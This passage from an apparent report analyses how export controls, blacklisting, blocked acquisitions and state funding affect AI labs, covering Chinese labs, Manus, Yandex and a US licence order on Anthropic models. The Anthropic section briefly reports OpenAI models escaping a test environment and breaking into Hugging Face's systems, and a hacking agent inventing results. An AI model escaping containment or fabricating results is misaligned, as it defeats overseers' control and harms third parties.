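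In inference, a model writes one token at a time, and the chip has to read all the active weights from memory for each token. For a model with 70 billion active parameters stored at one byte each, that means reading 70 gigabytes per token. The H100 can do this about 48 times a second (3,350 ÷ 70) and the H20 about 57 times (4,000 ÷ 70), so for a single user the weaker chip is roughly a fifth faster. A busy service handles many users together and can reuse each weight across them, which makes arithmetic matter more and reduces the H20's advantage. The H20 was still very useful for answering users, and the regulators' formula did not include its memory.

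The H20 also became more useful for training than people in 2023 expected. Much of the work in reinforcement learning, which DeepSeek used heavily for R1, is inference, because the model has to generate trial answers.

### The rules since 2025

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued its last major chip rule, the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have created a worldwide licensing system that treated groups of countries differently, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chip companies and several allied governments protested. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

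According to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, the administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and reversed the decision about three months later. Nvidia had to write off billions of dollars' worth of inventory. A lab typically plans its computing a year or more ahead, so even a three-month ban can disrupt its plans. After such a reversal, even a chip that is legal today is a risky basis for the next model.

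In December 2025, Trump said he would allow sales of the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption of refusal for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory slower than 6,500 gigabytes a second. Officials now consider each application for these chips on its merits. The H200 is well below both limits.

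Under the January rule, a worse chip shortage in the United States could also stop sales to China that would otherwise be legal. An exporter has to certify that sales to China won't delay any American customer's order or take factory capacity away from chips for American users. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau can't exceed half of what the exporter has shipped to American customers. An American laboratory must also test samples before the chips leave.

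Few Nvidia H200 chips reached Chinese labs, and for much of 2026 the obstacle was the Chinese government. *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reported in July that only a "very small quantity" had arrived in mainland China and Hong Kong. ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August, under Chinese import licences. According to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), the US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

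On November 17, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping US-approved AI chips to China. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter to October 25, and that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large imports. At about $30,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy only some 80,000 chips, so either Nvidia hadn't yet counted most of the 600,000 as sales or the 600,000 estimate is too high.

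Several large Chinese internet companies got about 10,000 H200s each. That is nearly five times as many chips as DeepSeek used to train V3, and in theory enough to repeat the run in 12 days. But it is only a fiftieth of the smallest system that Inflection's chief executive said his rivals wanted in 2025.

China's government wants its companies to depend less on American technology, and an imported H200 means one less order for a Chinese chip maker. But this policy also deprives Chinese labs of computing power that Washington was willing to let them have, so their shortage in late 2026 is a result of both Chinese policy and American controls.

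### What happens to a lab that rents?

For years, a Chinese lab could avoid the controls legally by using chips in someone else's data centre abroad. The 2023 rule stopped Chinese companies from buying restricted chips for their own foreign subsidiaries, but they could still rent the chips from a foreign cloud company. CSET expected officials to address this within a year, but it took three.

In May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters that they need a licence to supply restricted chips to a company headquartered in China, even if the chips go to another country. The bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, covers renting. It requires a licence for advanced chips going to any data centre that will supply a "significant" amount of computing to companies based in China or in other countries under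 an American arms embargo. It exempts the commercial recommendation systems of social networks and online shops.

Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as a combined TPP of 12 million. An H100 has a TPP of 15,824, so the threshold is equivalent to about 758 of them. The 2,048 H800s that DeepSeek used to train V3 have a combined TPP of 32 million, so a foreign cloud company would now need a licence to rent out a cluster that size. The same training run would take about five months on 758 chips. A lab can't avoid the threshold by splitting the work between several sites, because linked data centres count as one.

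Data centres that already supplied more than this have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The new rule also formally abolishes the AI Diffusion Rule, which nobody had enforced. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil unless the recipient is an American company. Officials consider these countries likely places for diversion, in which a buyer secretly sends chips on to a forbidden destination.

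Nobody knows how much computing Chinese labs get from chips diverted around export controls. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and a Chinese company, Megaspeed, and says some of the chips may have ended up in China. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that the controls rely on being able to check who uses a chip after it is sold, but provide no technical means of doing so. Counting only legal sales therefore overstates how short of chips Chinese labs are.

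### How a chip limit affects a lab's work

Suppose a lab needs 3 million chip-hours for its final training run and 9 million for experiments and failed attempts. That ratio is at the top of the range in Cottier and colleagues' study of training costs. The lab can finish everything in 50 days with 10,000 chips, but it needs 200 days with 2,500. If it has only 2,500, it can accept the delay and risk releasing an outdated model, or it can skip most of the experiments and start the final run with less idea of what works. Skipping them may be worse in the long run, because the experiments also teach researchers how to build the next model.

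If a new model becomes popular, the lab has to take chips away from research or limit how much people can use the model. Moonshot limited use by closing subscriptions when demand was highest, and lost revenue that could have paid for more computing.

A lab can also switch to chips from another manufacturer, but this takes time. Most AI software relies on CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and Huawei's Ascend chips use a different one. Engineers have to rewrite the small programs that perform the model's main calculations, check that the results match, and change how chips share work. Then they have to find out why the model runs slower than expected. At the pace of 2026, a lab that spends a few months on this can fall a whole generation of models behind.

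Inference is usually easier to move than training. The weights no longer change, and a relatively small group of chips can handle each request, so a fault affects only some users. In a training run, thousands of chips must stay synchronized for weeks, and one faulty chip can stop them all.

### DeepSeek moved to Huawei one step at a time

DeepSeek started with its parent company's A100s, but it trained V3 on H800s, which were legal to export because the links between chips were slower. Its engineers reorganised the training so that chips kept calculating while data moved between them, which made up for much of the lost speed.

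After R1 became famous in January 2025, Chinese officials encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's Ascend chips, the Financial Times reported that August. DeepSeek tried to train its next model on them but could not complete a successful run, even with a team of Huawei engineers in its office. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept working on using Ascend for inference. The newspaper's sources blamed these problems for much of the model's delay, but one also said preparing the data had taken longer than planned.

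DeepSeek released improved versions of V3 while it worked on a successor. In an unusually frank report on one of these, V3.2, DeepSeek attributed the model's narrower knowledge of the world, compared with the leading closed models, to having used less computing in training. V4 came out in April 2026, 16 months after V3. Zhipu released a new version of GLM about every two months over much of the same period, so a Chinese lab could evidently move faster, though Zhipu's versions may have been smaller improvements.

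TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (December 2026) reports that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were handling a substantial part of the live traffic for V4.1 Flash, one of DeepSeek's newer models. DeepSeek also published the software, so other labs can avoid repeating much of the work. This is real progress, but it doesn't prove that DeepSeek has solved its training problem, because a lab can train a model on Nvidia chips and then serve it on Huawei's.

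Meituan's LongCat-2.0 is better evidence that Chinese chips can now train large models. DeepSeek couldn't do this in 2025, but Meituan could a year later.

DeepSeek is also trying to get much more computing power. In October, Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026) cited a report that the lab had doubled its fundraising target to about 100 billion yuan, with computing power as the main priority. The lab is building a large data centre in Ulanqab, in Inner Mongolia. An analyst in the article expected most leading Chinese models to have 5 trillion to 8 trillion parameters by 2027, at least three times as many as LongCat-2.0.

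### How large is the gap?

Epoch AI, in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), estimated that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, also in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Horinger is one of the largest AI data centres in China, and Colossus 2 is the largest in the world.

China has plenty of electricity, so power isn't the main reason for the shortage. Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and even its best chips do less computing for the same power. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite an estimate that Huawei's production capacity was 5.3% of Nvidia's in 2025 and would fall to 2.2% by 2027, because Nvidia was expected to grow faster. China's memory makers are behind too, which matters because the United States has also restricted exports of advanced high-bandwidth memory (HBM) since 2024.

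Comparing two buildings can mislead, because a Chinese lab may use several sites, rent chips abroad or own older Nvidia hardware, and SpaceX doesn't use all of Colossus 2 for one model. The 7% figure fairly indicates how far China is from building the largest single clusters with its own chips, but it is a poor measure of how much computing power DeepSeek or Moonshot has.

The gap per chip is smaller. Nvidia's B300, the most powerful chip in Del Sozzo and colleagues' data, has 23.6 times the H20's TPP but only 3.54 times the H200's. TPP measures theoretical peak performance and ignores memory, so the real difference depends on the task. Chinese labs' more serious problem is the number of chips. The H200 is only slightly better than Huawei's Ascend 910C, so losing it would not hurt them very much if they could get enough 910Cs.

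Chinese labs have much less computing power than American ones, but so far their models are only about seven months behind on average. This is partly because Chinese labs can copy methods that other labs paid to discover, and partly because performance rises slowly with computing power. A lab with a tenth of the chips gets a model that is only somewhat worse.

### Do controls make labs more efficient?

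Many people argue that the export controls backfired by forcing Chinese labs to use limited hardware more efficiently. DeepSeek's work on the H800 is the best example, because its engineers were solving a problem that American regulators had created. A lab with full-speed H100s would have had less reason to do that work.

Jin and colleagues found some statistical support for this by tracking how often developers made their own copies of software projects related to language models around major American policy decisions. Weekly copies per project rose by 0.143 for projects linked to China and by 0.012 for those linked to the United States. The difference was largest around controls that directly limited access to chips. After October 2022, Chinese researchers also focused more on subjects such as compressing models and running them efficiently.

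The effect on software copies is small in absolute terms, about one extra copy per project every seven weeks. The effect of the 2022 controls is also hard to separate from that of ChatGPT, which was released less than eight weeks later and gave everyone a reason to work on language models. Jin and colleagues describe their results as associations and don't show that the controls caused the shift.

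Labs also pursue efficiency for reasons unrelated to export controls. Google could legally buy any chip when it worked on mixture-of-experts models, and China's price war gave every lab there a reason to make inference cheaper. We also hear mostly about the labs that adapted well, since a lab that failed to adapt would have had little to publish.

The controls probably pushed Chinese engineers towards certain kinds of efficiency, but that doesn't necessarily give their labs an advantage, because American labs can read DeepSeek's papers and use the same methods on far more chips. DeepSeek itself seems to see efficiency as only a partial substitute for chips, since it is trying to raise 100 billion yuan mainly for computing.

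### Which labs ended because they lacked chips?

None of the well-documented endings since 2022 was clearly caused mainly by export controls or a chip shortage. Inflection, Adept, Character.AI and Stability AI could all legally buy any chip on the market, and they gave up on the race because of cost or too few users. xAI lost its founders while it had some of the largest clusters in the world.

China's six tigers make a better comparison because all of them faced the 2022 and 2023 chip rules. Only Baichuan and 01.AI gave up training large general models, and Zhipu carried on even though it was also on the US Entity List. The chip rules affected all six, so they can't by themselves explain why only two stopped.

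It could still have contributed, because a shortage of chips can turn into a shortage of money. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that the B300 gives 5.16 times as much TPP per dollar as the H20. A Chinese lab that spent $100 million on H20s therefore got the arithmetic that an American lab could buy for about $19 million. If the Chinese lab then went bankrupt, its accounts would show that it had run out of money, but the controls would have been part of the reason. (With the H200, the difference falls to 2.57 times.)

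Some signs do help to tell the causes apart:

| Sign | If money is the problem | If chips are the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | Nearly gone | Unspent |
| Suppliers | Unpaid and demanding money | Sold out, or unable to get a licence |
| Customers | Too few, or paying too little | Waiting for access |
| After raising more money | The lab resumes training | Little changes until chips arrive |

Stability AI was short of money, with little revenue and unpaid cloud bills. Moonshot's problem in July 2026 was a lack of chips, which forced it to turn away customers who wanted to pay. It survived easily because a lab with customers and willing investors can usually wait for chips.

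Baichuan is harder to classify. It announced its turn to medicine in April 2025, the month the United States stopped H20 sales, but its founder says it has 3 billion yuan (about $420 million) in the bank. At $2 per chip-hour, that would pay for about 75 training runs like V3's, or about 15 if computing cost five times as much. When H20 sales resumed a few months later, Baichuan did not go back to general models, though the loss of its co-founders may have made a return difficult. Neither a chip shortage nor a lack of money seems to have forced the decision, and Baichuan's founder appears to have concluded that medicine was a better business.

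01.AI is a slightly better candidate. It stopped its largest pretraining runs in late 2024, a year after the H800 became illegal to sell to China, and a lab that hadn't bought enough H800s by then would have struggled to repeat DeepSeek's work. But H20s were still legal, and 01.AI could also have rented chips abroad. Controls may have raised the cost of competing, but competing would have been very expensive anyway.

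This comparison leaves out labs that were never founded. An engineer who couldn't get chips in 2023 may have stayed at Alibaba instead of starting a company, and no list of closures would include that. The number of new entrants in 2026 suggests that such cases haven't been common enough to stop new labs from appearing.

### Do the controls work, then?

Whether export controls have worked depends on what they are for. Their official aim in 2022 and 2023 was to limit China's military use of advanced AI, not to remove companies from the market, so the survival of DeepSeek or Moonshot doesn't show that they failed. But it does mean American officials can't count on chip rules to keep strong Chinese models off the market.

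Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that the export controls can preserve a lead for long. They compare the controls to Britain's attempt to keep its textile machinery secret during the Industrial Revolution, which did not stop the United States and continental Europe from building rival industries. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a skilled mechanic could rebuild a spinning machine from memory, whereas making an advanced AI chip takes equipment that very few companies can produce. Even so, Huawei's progress from failed training runs in 2025 to serving DeepSeek's users in 2026 fits their view.

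A control can matter to a lab without lasting for decades, though. A nine-month delay could have put Zhipu out of business in 2026 if investors had been less willing to help. The new limit on renting may provide a clearer test than any earlier rule. If a Chinese lab with plenty of money and customers stops training after February 17, 2027, because its foreign data centre couldn't get a licence, it will be the first good example of a lab that ended for lack of chips.

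## What happens when a government acts against a particular lab?

Chip rules apply to every lab in a country, but a government can also act against one lab by name. It can cut the lab off from its suppliers, investors, customers or a possible buyer. No well-known lab has closed because of such a measure yet, but the Russian search company Yandex split in two, and Anthropic had to switch off its best models for everyone, including Americans.

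### What each measure cuts off

| Measure | What the lab loses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List entry | American supplies, such as chips and software | Zhipu, January 2025 |
| Investment rules | Money from investors in the country that made the rules | American funds and Chinese labs, since January 2025 |
| Merger or technology-export review | The chance to sell to a foreign buyer | Manus, April 2026 |
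| Sanctions | Banks, foreign owners and staff | Yandex's leaders, 2022 |
| Licence order on a model | Customers | Anthropic, June 2026 |

When the US government puts a company on the Entity List, suppliers need an American licence to send it anything that US export rules cover, and officials usually refuse to grant one. The rules also cover some foreign products, if they contain enough American parts or if their makers used certain American technology. Officials from the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy, State and the Treasury decide together who goes on the list (齐, 2026, *美国政府暂缓拉黑DeepSeek、长鑫存储等百余家中企*). They can add a company by majority vote, but removing one takes a unanimous vote. Being listed doesn't freeze the company's bank accounts, and Americans may still use its chatbot or download its open weights.

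Investment rules work through the people with the money. Since January 2025, the United States has barred American investors from backing Chinese companies that train a model with more than 10²⁵ calculations, and has made them report investments in companies that use more than 10²³. A common way to estimate the number is:

training calculations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Training DeepSeek's V3 took about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10²⁴, operations. An American fund could therefore have invested in a lab training V3 if it told the Treasury and the model had no military purpose, but not in a lab using about three times as much computing. Enforcement has been slow. *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026) reports that the first fine under these rules came in October 2026, over a Chinese robotics deal.

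A review of a merger or a technology export can stop a lab's owners from selling it abroad. Sanctions are harsher, because they can freeze assets, and banks and employees often leave even when the law doesn't require it. A licence order on a model stops the lab from serving anyone who needs a licence and doesn't have one, but it doesn't affect the lab's chips or money.

### Zhipu had already stopped buying American chips

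The US Commerce Department put Zhipu and nine of its subsidiaries on the Entity List on January 16, 2025. eWeek's *Zhipu Leads China's 'AI Tigers' With Hong Kong IPO* reports that officials alleged the company was working with China's military. Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis.

Zhipu was preparing to go public, so it had to tell investors how the entry had affected it. It said the entry had changed very little. Since August 2023, well over a year before the entry, Zhipu had bought nothing covered by US export rules. It rented computing from Chinese cloud companies, whose services the rules did not cover, and had no plans to build its own data centre.

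Zhipu's list of suppliers supports this. In 2023, four of its five largest suppliers sold it computing hardware. Only one did in 2024, and in the first half of 2025 all five sold it computing as a service. Zhipu therefore made most of its switch from buying hardware to renting computing before it was added to the Entity List, probably because the general chip rules had already made the best hardware hard to buy.

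Zhipu also kept growing after it was added to the Entity List. Its research spending rose 86% in the first half of 2025, to 1.59 billion yuan. Its sales of models installed on customers' own machines in Southeast Asia rose from 1.1 million yuan in all of 2024 to 17.9 million in those six months, all of it from one telecommunications company in Malaysia. That is only one contract, but it shows that a company on the list can still win customers abroad.

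Zhipu also told investors that no important shareholder, customer or supplier had left because of the entry. Although a company selling shares has an interest in playing down such a risk, the claim is fairly believable because Zhipu grew in 2026 and could face legal action for misleading investors.

The assurance depended on the United States not widening the rules. Zhipu relies on Chinese cloud companies for computing, so it could lose access if Washington cut off their chip supply, even if Zhipu had never ordered a chip itself. Under the rules at the time, subsidiaries that were not on the list could still buy American goods as long as they didn't pass them on. Zhipu set up a compliance programme to keep its listed and unlisted companies apart. It had not yet asked the United States to remove it from the list, though it intended to.

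Hong Kong's stock exchange does not have to follow the Entity List, and Zhipu went public there less than a year after the US added it to the list. Caixin's *Zhipu AI Seeks Up to $640 Million in Hong Kong IPO* (2025) valued the company at HK$51.8 billion ($6.7 billion) at the offer price. The sale raised about HK$4.35 billion, not counting an option to sell extra shares. More than HK$2.98 billion, over two-thirds of the total, came from 11 "cornerstone" investors, who agree before trading begins to buy a fixed amount, according to a notice from Zhipu's lawyers that Conventus Law published. Zhipu did not offer the shares to American investors.

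Chinese support also arrived quickly. In March 2025, two months after Zhipu was added to the list, investment companies owned by the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu invested a reported 1.8 billion yuan in it. The US action may have encouraged them, but they might well have invested anyway, since Zhipu already had state investors before it was listed.

### Why is DeepSeek not on the Entity List?

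DeepSeek was nearly blacklisted, as Zhipu had been. In June 2026, Reuters reported that the committee had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies in 2025, but that the Trump administration had held off to avoid a quarrel with Beijing. The committee's approval normally leads to a listing (Stan, 2026, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*). A senior State Department official had accused DeepSeek of supporting China's military and intelligence operations.

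The delay was part of a wider pause in additions to the list. According to 齐, the United States had added nobody since October 2025, the longest gap in more than ten years. One of Reuters' sources said that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, had been trying to keep Chinese companies off the list since late 2025. China's foreign ministry responded by urging the United States to stop "weaponizing" trade and technology. Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026) quoted experts who called the delay a positive signal.

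DeepSeek does not appear to have been added to the list since then. Tencent was among the backers of DeepSeek's October funding round, according to Peng. The threat of a listing evidently didn't deter Chinese investors, who had known about it for nearly four months.

A listing would probably hurt DeepSeek less than it sounds. The company already needs a licence for Nvidia's better chips, and Nvidia has stopped shipping those to China. Losing access to weaker chips and ordinary American software would be a nuisance, but DeepSeek's published weights would stay online and American companies could keep running them.

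The committee also approved an entry for CXMT, China's main maker of memory chips, which may matter more to DeepSeek in the long run. Huawei's AI chips need advanced memory, and China is short of it. If a listing made it harder for CXMT to get American equipment and spare parts, every Chinese lab that relies on Huawei could wait longer for chips.

### How China undid the sale of Manus

Manus had tried to leave China's reach before Meta bought it. The company launched its agent in March 2025 and raised $75 million that spring in a round led by the American venture firm Benchmark. It then closed most of its Chinese operations, laid off staff and moved to Singapore. Its parent company, Butterfly Effect, re-incorporated there, which helped it avoid American restrictions on investing in Chinese AI companies, according to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment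 Rules* (2026).

The move worked with American investors but not with the Chinese government. China Money Network's *Manus Secures Over $500 Million Funding Post China’s Rejection of Meta’s Acquisition* (2026) gives the dates:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | Meta agrees to buy Manus, whose sales have reached a rate of $100 million a year |
| January 2026 | China's commerce ministry starts to review the deal |
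| April 27 | The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) orders the parties to undo it |
| June | Meta cuts ties with Manus |
| August | Manus announces its return to independence |
| October 8 | Manus announces new funding |

The legal ground for the order seems to have been national security. In January, the commerce ministry said it would check the deal against China's laws on export controls, technology exports and investment abroad. But the order in April came from the NDRC, China's top economic planning agency, and it prohibited a foreign investment. That fits China's 2021 rules on security reviews, which allow the NDRC to prohibit a foreign purchase that threatens national security and, if the sale has gone through, to make the parties undo it.

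China could undo the purchase because it had leverage over both companies, even though Meta is American and Manus was Singaporean. Manus's founders are Chinese, and its engineers had built the product in China before the company moved to Singapore. Meta's social networks don't operate in China, but in 2024 it earned more than $18 billion from Chinese advertisers who wanted to reach customers elsewhere, about nine times the price of Manus.

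The separation took Manus back towards China. In June, The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026) relayed a report that the company was considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China. The early investors buying it back included Tencent and two Chinese venture firms, HSG and ZhenFund. All three also joined the October round of over $500 million, led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026). Manus is now reopening its Beijing office and hiring heavily, Peng reports.

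Manus didn't disclose its valuation, but it had reportedly been aiming for $4 billion, twice what Meta paid. If Manus got that price, its founders and early investors may have gained from the order.

Manus lost time while it was changing hands. During that period, an open-source agent called OpenClaw quickly became popular with developers, and OpenAI hired its creator to lead work on personal agents. Manus has since launched Cue, an app that gives agents their own phone numbers and digital wallets with spending limits. It is a reasonable comeback, but OpenAI and Meta are working on the same kind of product.

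### Yandex became two companies

Yandex had much more trouble than Manus because it needed both Russia and the West. It ran Russia's largest search engine and was one of the country's two main developers of large language models, along with the state-controlled bank Sber. But its parent company, Yandex N.V., was Dutch, and its shares traded on Nasdaq in New York.

Russia invaded Ukraine on February 24, 2022, and Nasdaq stopped trading in Yandex's shares four days later. The halt gave holders of $1.25 billion of Yandex's bonds the right to demand early repayment, and the company warned that it couldn't pay them all. It later settled with them. The European Union accused Yandex of promoting Russian state media in its search results, and sanctioned its deputy chief executive in March and its founder and chief executive, Arkady Volozh, in June. Both resigned. Western export controls also cut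 off the supply of new AI chips.

Yandex kept developing models while Russia was at war and under sanctions. In June 2022 it published the weights of YaLM 100B, one of the largest open-weight language models at the time. But as a Dutch company with American shareholders, Yandex couldn't run a Russian search engine for long under those conditions.

Yandex N.V. needed the Russian government's approval to sell its Russian businesses, and the government's rules required sellers from "unfriendly" countries to accept at least 50% less than the market value. In February 2024, the company agreed to sell the businesses to a group of Russian investors, including some of the managers, for 475 billion roubles (about $5.2 billion), paid partly in cash and partly in Yandex N.V.'s own shares. In late 2021, the stock market had valued the whole company at around $30 billion.

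The businesses it sold had brought in over 95% of its revenue. It kept a data centre in Finland, about 1,300 staff and a few young businesses outside Russia, including one in self-driving cars and one in cloud computing for AI. The European Union lifted its sanctions on Volozh in March 2024, after he had condemned the invasion as barbaric, and he took charge of the company. It renamed itself Nebius, and its shares started trading again that October. Nebius now rents out Nvidia chips. In September 2025 it signed a contract with Microsoft worth at least $17.4 billion, over three times what the Russian businesses had sold for.

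The legal company and the founder moved west, but most of the engineers, the models and the users stayed in Russia, where the new owners kept the Yandex name. If the lab is the company that trains new general models, it survived in Russia, and Nebius is a supplier to other labs. The Russian company has come to depend more on other developers' work, though. It said that it started YandexGPT 5 Pro, its leading model of early 2025, from the weights of one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

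Yandex's owners eventually gave up on the old arrangement after a stock exchange, the European Union and the Russian state each made it harder to maintain, though no government ordered the split. The sanctions did little to stop Russians from using Yandex's models, but they removed its foreign owners. Russia's own rules cut the price those owners could get for the company by at least half.

### The United States restricts an American lab

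In June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreigner access to its two most advanced models. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the order covered foreigners everywhere, including those living in the United States. One of the models was evidently Fable 5, since the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, calls the case the "Fable precedent" in a research note.

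That last part made the order almost impossible to comply with. American export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner in California as an export to that person's home country. An AI company normally knows a customer's email address and payment card, but not their citizenship. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched off both models for everyone. Businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning, and their contracts gave them no remedy.

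Officials were reportedly worried about hacking. Anthropic had said that an early version of its strongest model could find serious security holes in every major operating system and web browser without human help. In September 2025, Anthropic had already discovered that a group it linked to the Chinese state was using its coding agent to attack about 30 organisations. The agent did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, though it also invented some results, which the attackers had to check.

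Requiring a licence for foreign access is poorly suited to some of these risks. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that regulators focus too much on who may use a model and too little on how its owner runs it. A month after the order, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. No foreign customer was involved, so a similar licence order for OpenAI would have made no difference. Foreigners could also soon download Moonshot's Kimi K3, which is capable of some of the same attacks. But K3 was far weaker at hacking than the best American models, so keeping those models from foreign attackers could still have helped for a few months.

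Access came back in stages. In the same month, the Commerce Department authorised releasing the models to specific trusted partners, according to a June note by the law firm Mayer Brown. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute was testing Claude Mythos 5, another of Anthropic's most capable models. By November, the public could use Fable 5.2, a newer version of Fable 5.

The order doesn't seem to have done Anthropic much financial harm. The company made its first adjusted operating profit in that quarter, and customers could still use its older models. The harm might have been much greater if the order had lasted a year, because few labs could lose their best product in most of their market and still pay for the next training run. Anthropic said in September 2025 that nearly 80% of consumer use of Claude came from outside the United States.

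Anthropic could do little to prepare for this. Zhipu replaced its American suppliers over more than a year, but Anthropic lost its customers at short notice. Even a wealthy lab can't quickly find enough new customers at home, and Anthropic had also cut off its existing customers there.

### China drafts its own limits

On October 16, 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026). Under the draft, a company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain free to export and that one aim of the draft was to prevent misuse.

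The draft doesn't name any lab, but officials would decide on exports case by case, so they could stop one company's plans while allowing another's. China used its technology list this way in 2020, when it added recommendation algorithms and gained a say in whether ByteDance could sell TikTok.

The American order stopped foreigners from using a model, even on Anthropic's own computers. The Chinese draft covers the transfer of the technology itself, but not access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. Moonshot could still sell access to Kimi from servers in China. A contract like Zhipu's in Malaysia might need a licence, because Zhipu installed its software on the customer's machines.

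The draft is more lenient toward open-weight models. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and it promises simpler licensing for open-source exports. This makes sense for China, since free models have brought its labs many users abroad. It could also give a lab another reason to publish its weights, though officials could still refuse a license under the simpler procedure.

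The rules have some effect even as a draft. Companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect, according to *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026) in ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology. Such rules would also have made Manus's move to Singapore harder, because agents are on the draft list and Manus might have needed a licence to take its own code.

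### Which measures do the most damage?

The damage has depended mainly on whether the lab could replace what it lost. Zhipu found computing power in China, and Manus found new owners there. Yandex could not find another stock market where its shares would trade at their old value, so its owners accepted a very low price.

The effect of a blocked sale also depends on the lab's finances. Manus is a somewhat misleading example because it had strong revenue and didn't need Meta's money to survive, while many labs sell because they have run out of other options. If a regulator had made Amazon undo its deal with Adept in 2024, Adept would have had to return about $330 million and resume raising money for models it could no longer afford. It would probably have closed. Blocking a sale is therefore the measure most likely to make a weak lab close, even when the government only means to keep it in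 the country.

The Entity List has been much less effective against labs, partly because the general chip rules had already imposed most of the same restrictions by the time the United States listed Zhipu. A listing might have been devastating in 2021, when a Chinese lab could still buy Nvidia's best chips and would have planned its research around them.

Zhipu, DeepSeek and Manus all raised large sums from Chinese investors after a government had acted against them or threatened to. Most of this money would probably have come anyway, because Chinese investors were keen on AI in general in 2026. Moonshot also raised large sums from them, and its valuation rose eightfold in about seven months, though no government had taken comparable measures against it. Government action most clearly affected who could provide the money. Benchmark led Manus's funding round in 2025, and Chinese firms led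 the one in 2026.

The Manus order may have a larger effect on labs that don't exist yet. A Chinese founder who hopes to sell to an American company now has to consider moving abroad before developing any valuable technology, when the company has little money and no product. Some will start abroad. Others will stay and accept that any buyer will have to be Chinese, which leaves them with fewer options if they can't pay for the next model.

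## Does state backing keep a lab alive?

Governments also spend money to keep labs going. In 2026, Canada agreed to buy shares in Cohere, and state-backed Chinese institutions invested in DeepSeek. Governments supported AI long before either company existed, and two attempts from the 1980s ended badly for different reasons.

### Japan's ten-year plan and the Pentagon's favourite computer

In 1982, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) started the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year attempt to build computers that could reason by drawing conclusions from stored facts and rules. MITI hoped that these computers would eventually translate languages and hold conversations.

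The ministry set up a research institute in Tokyo called ICOT, and companies such as Fujitsu, Hitachi and NEC lent it researchers. ICOT measured speed in logical inferences per second, where one inference is a single step of reasoning, such as concluding that Socrates is mortal because he is a man and all men are mortal. It aimed for 100 million to a billion inferences a second, at least a thousand times the speed of a typical machine of the time. The project cost about 54 billion yen, or roughly $400 million at 1992 exchange rates, slightly less than Zhipu spent on research in 2025 alone.

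ICOT built its machines, and the fastest roughly reached the bottom of the target range. By then hardly anyone wanted them, because ordinary workstations had become fast and cheap, while ICOT's programs needed special hardware. Hand-written logical rules had also turned out to be a poor way of understanding language. In 1992, MITI offered the software free to anyone. ICOT spent two more years moving it to ordinary computers and closed in 1995.

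The funding kept ICOT's researchers at work for a decade without customers. A start-up with the same idea would probably have failed around 1987, when the market for specialised AI computers collapsed. But the funding also made it easy for ICOT to continue with a design that buyers elsewhere had already rejected.

The Japanese project alarmed Americans, and in 1983 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, responded with a large programme of its own. Danny Hillis and Sheryl Handler founded Thinking Machines Corporation in Massachusetts that year. (Mira Murati's Thinking Machines Lab is unrelated.) Their Connection Machine split a problem among up to 65,536 very simple processors. DARPA paid for the prototype and then helped universities and government laboratories buy more.

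Thinking Machines' sales reached about $65 million in 1990. The next year, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that DARPA had been steering purchases towards the company, and competitors complained. DARPA became more even-handed just as defence budgets were shrinking after the Cold War. Thinking Machines had too few commercial customers to replace the lost orders. It lost about $17 million in 1992 and filed for bankruptcy in August 1994.

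A company that sells to the state can mistake one generous buyer for a market, because a subsidised sale looks like any other sale in its accounts. A grant can be less dangerous in this respect because everyone can see when it ends.

### Five kinds of support

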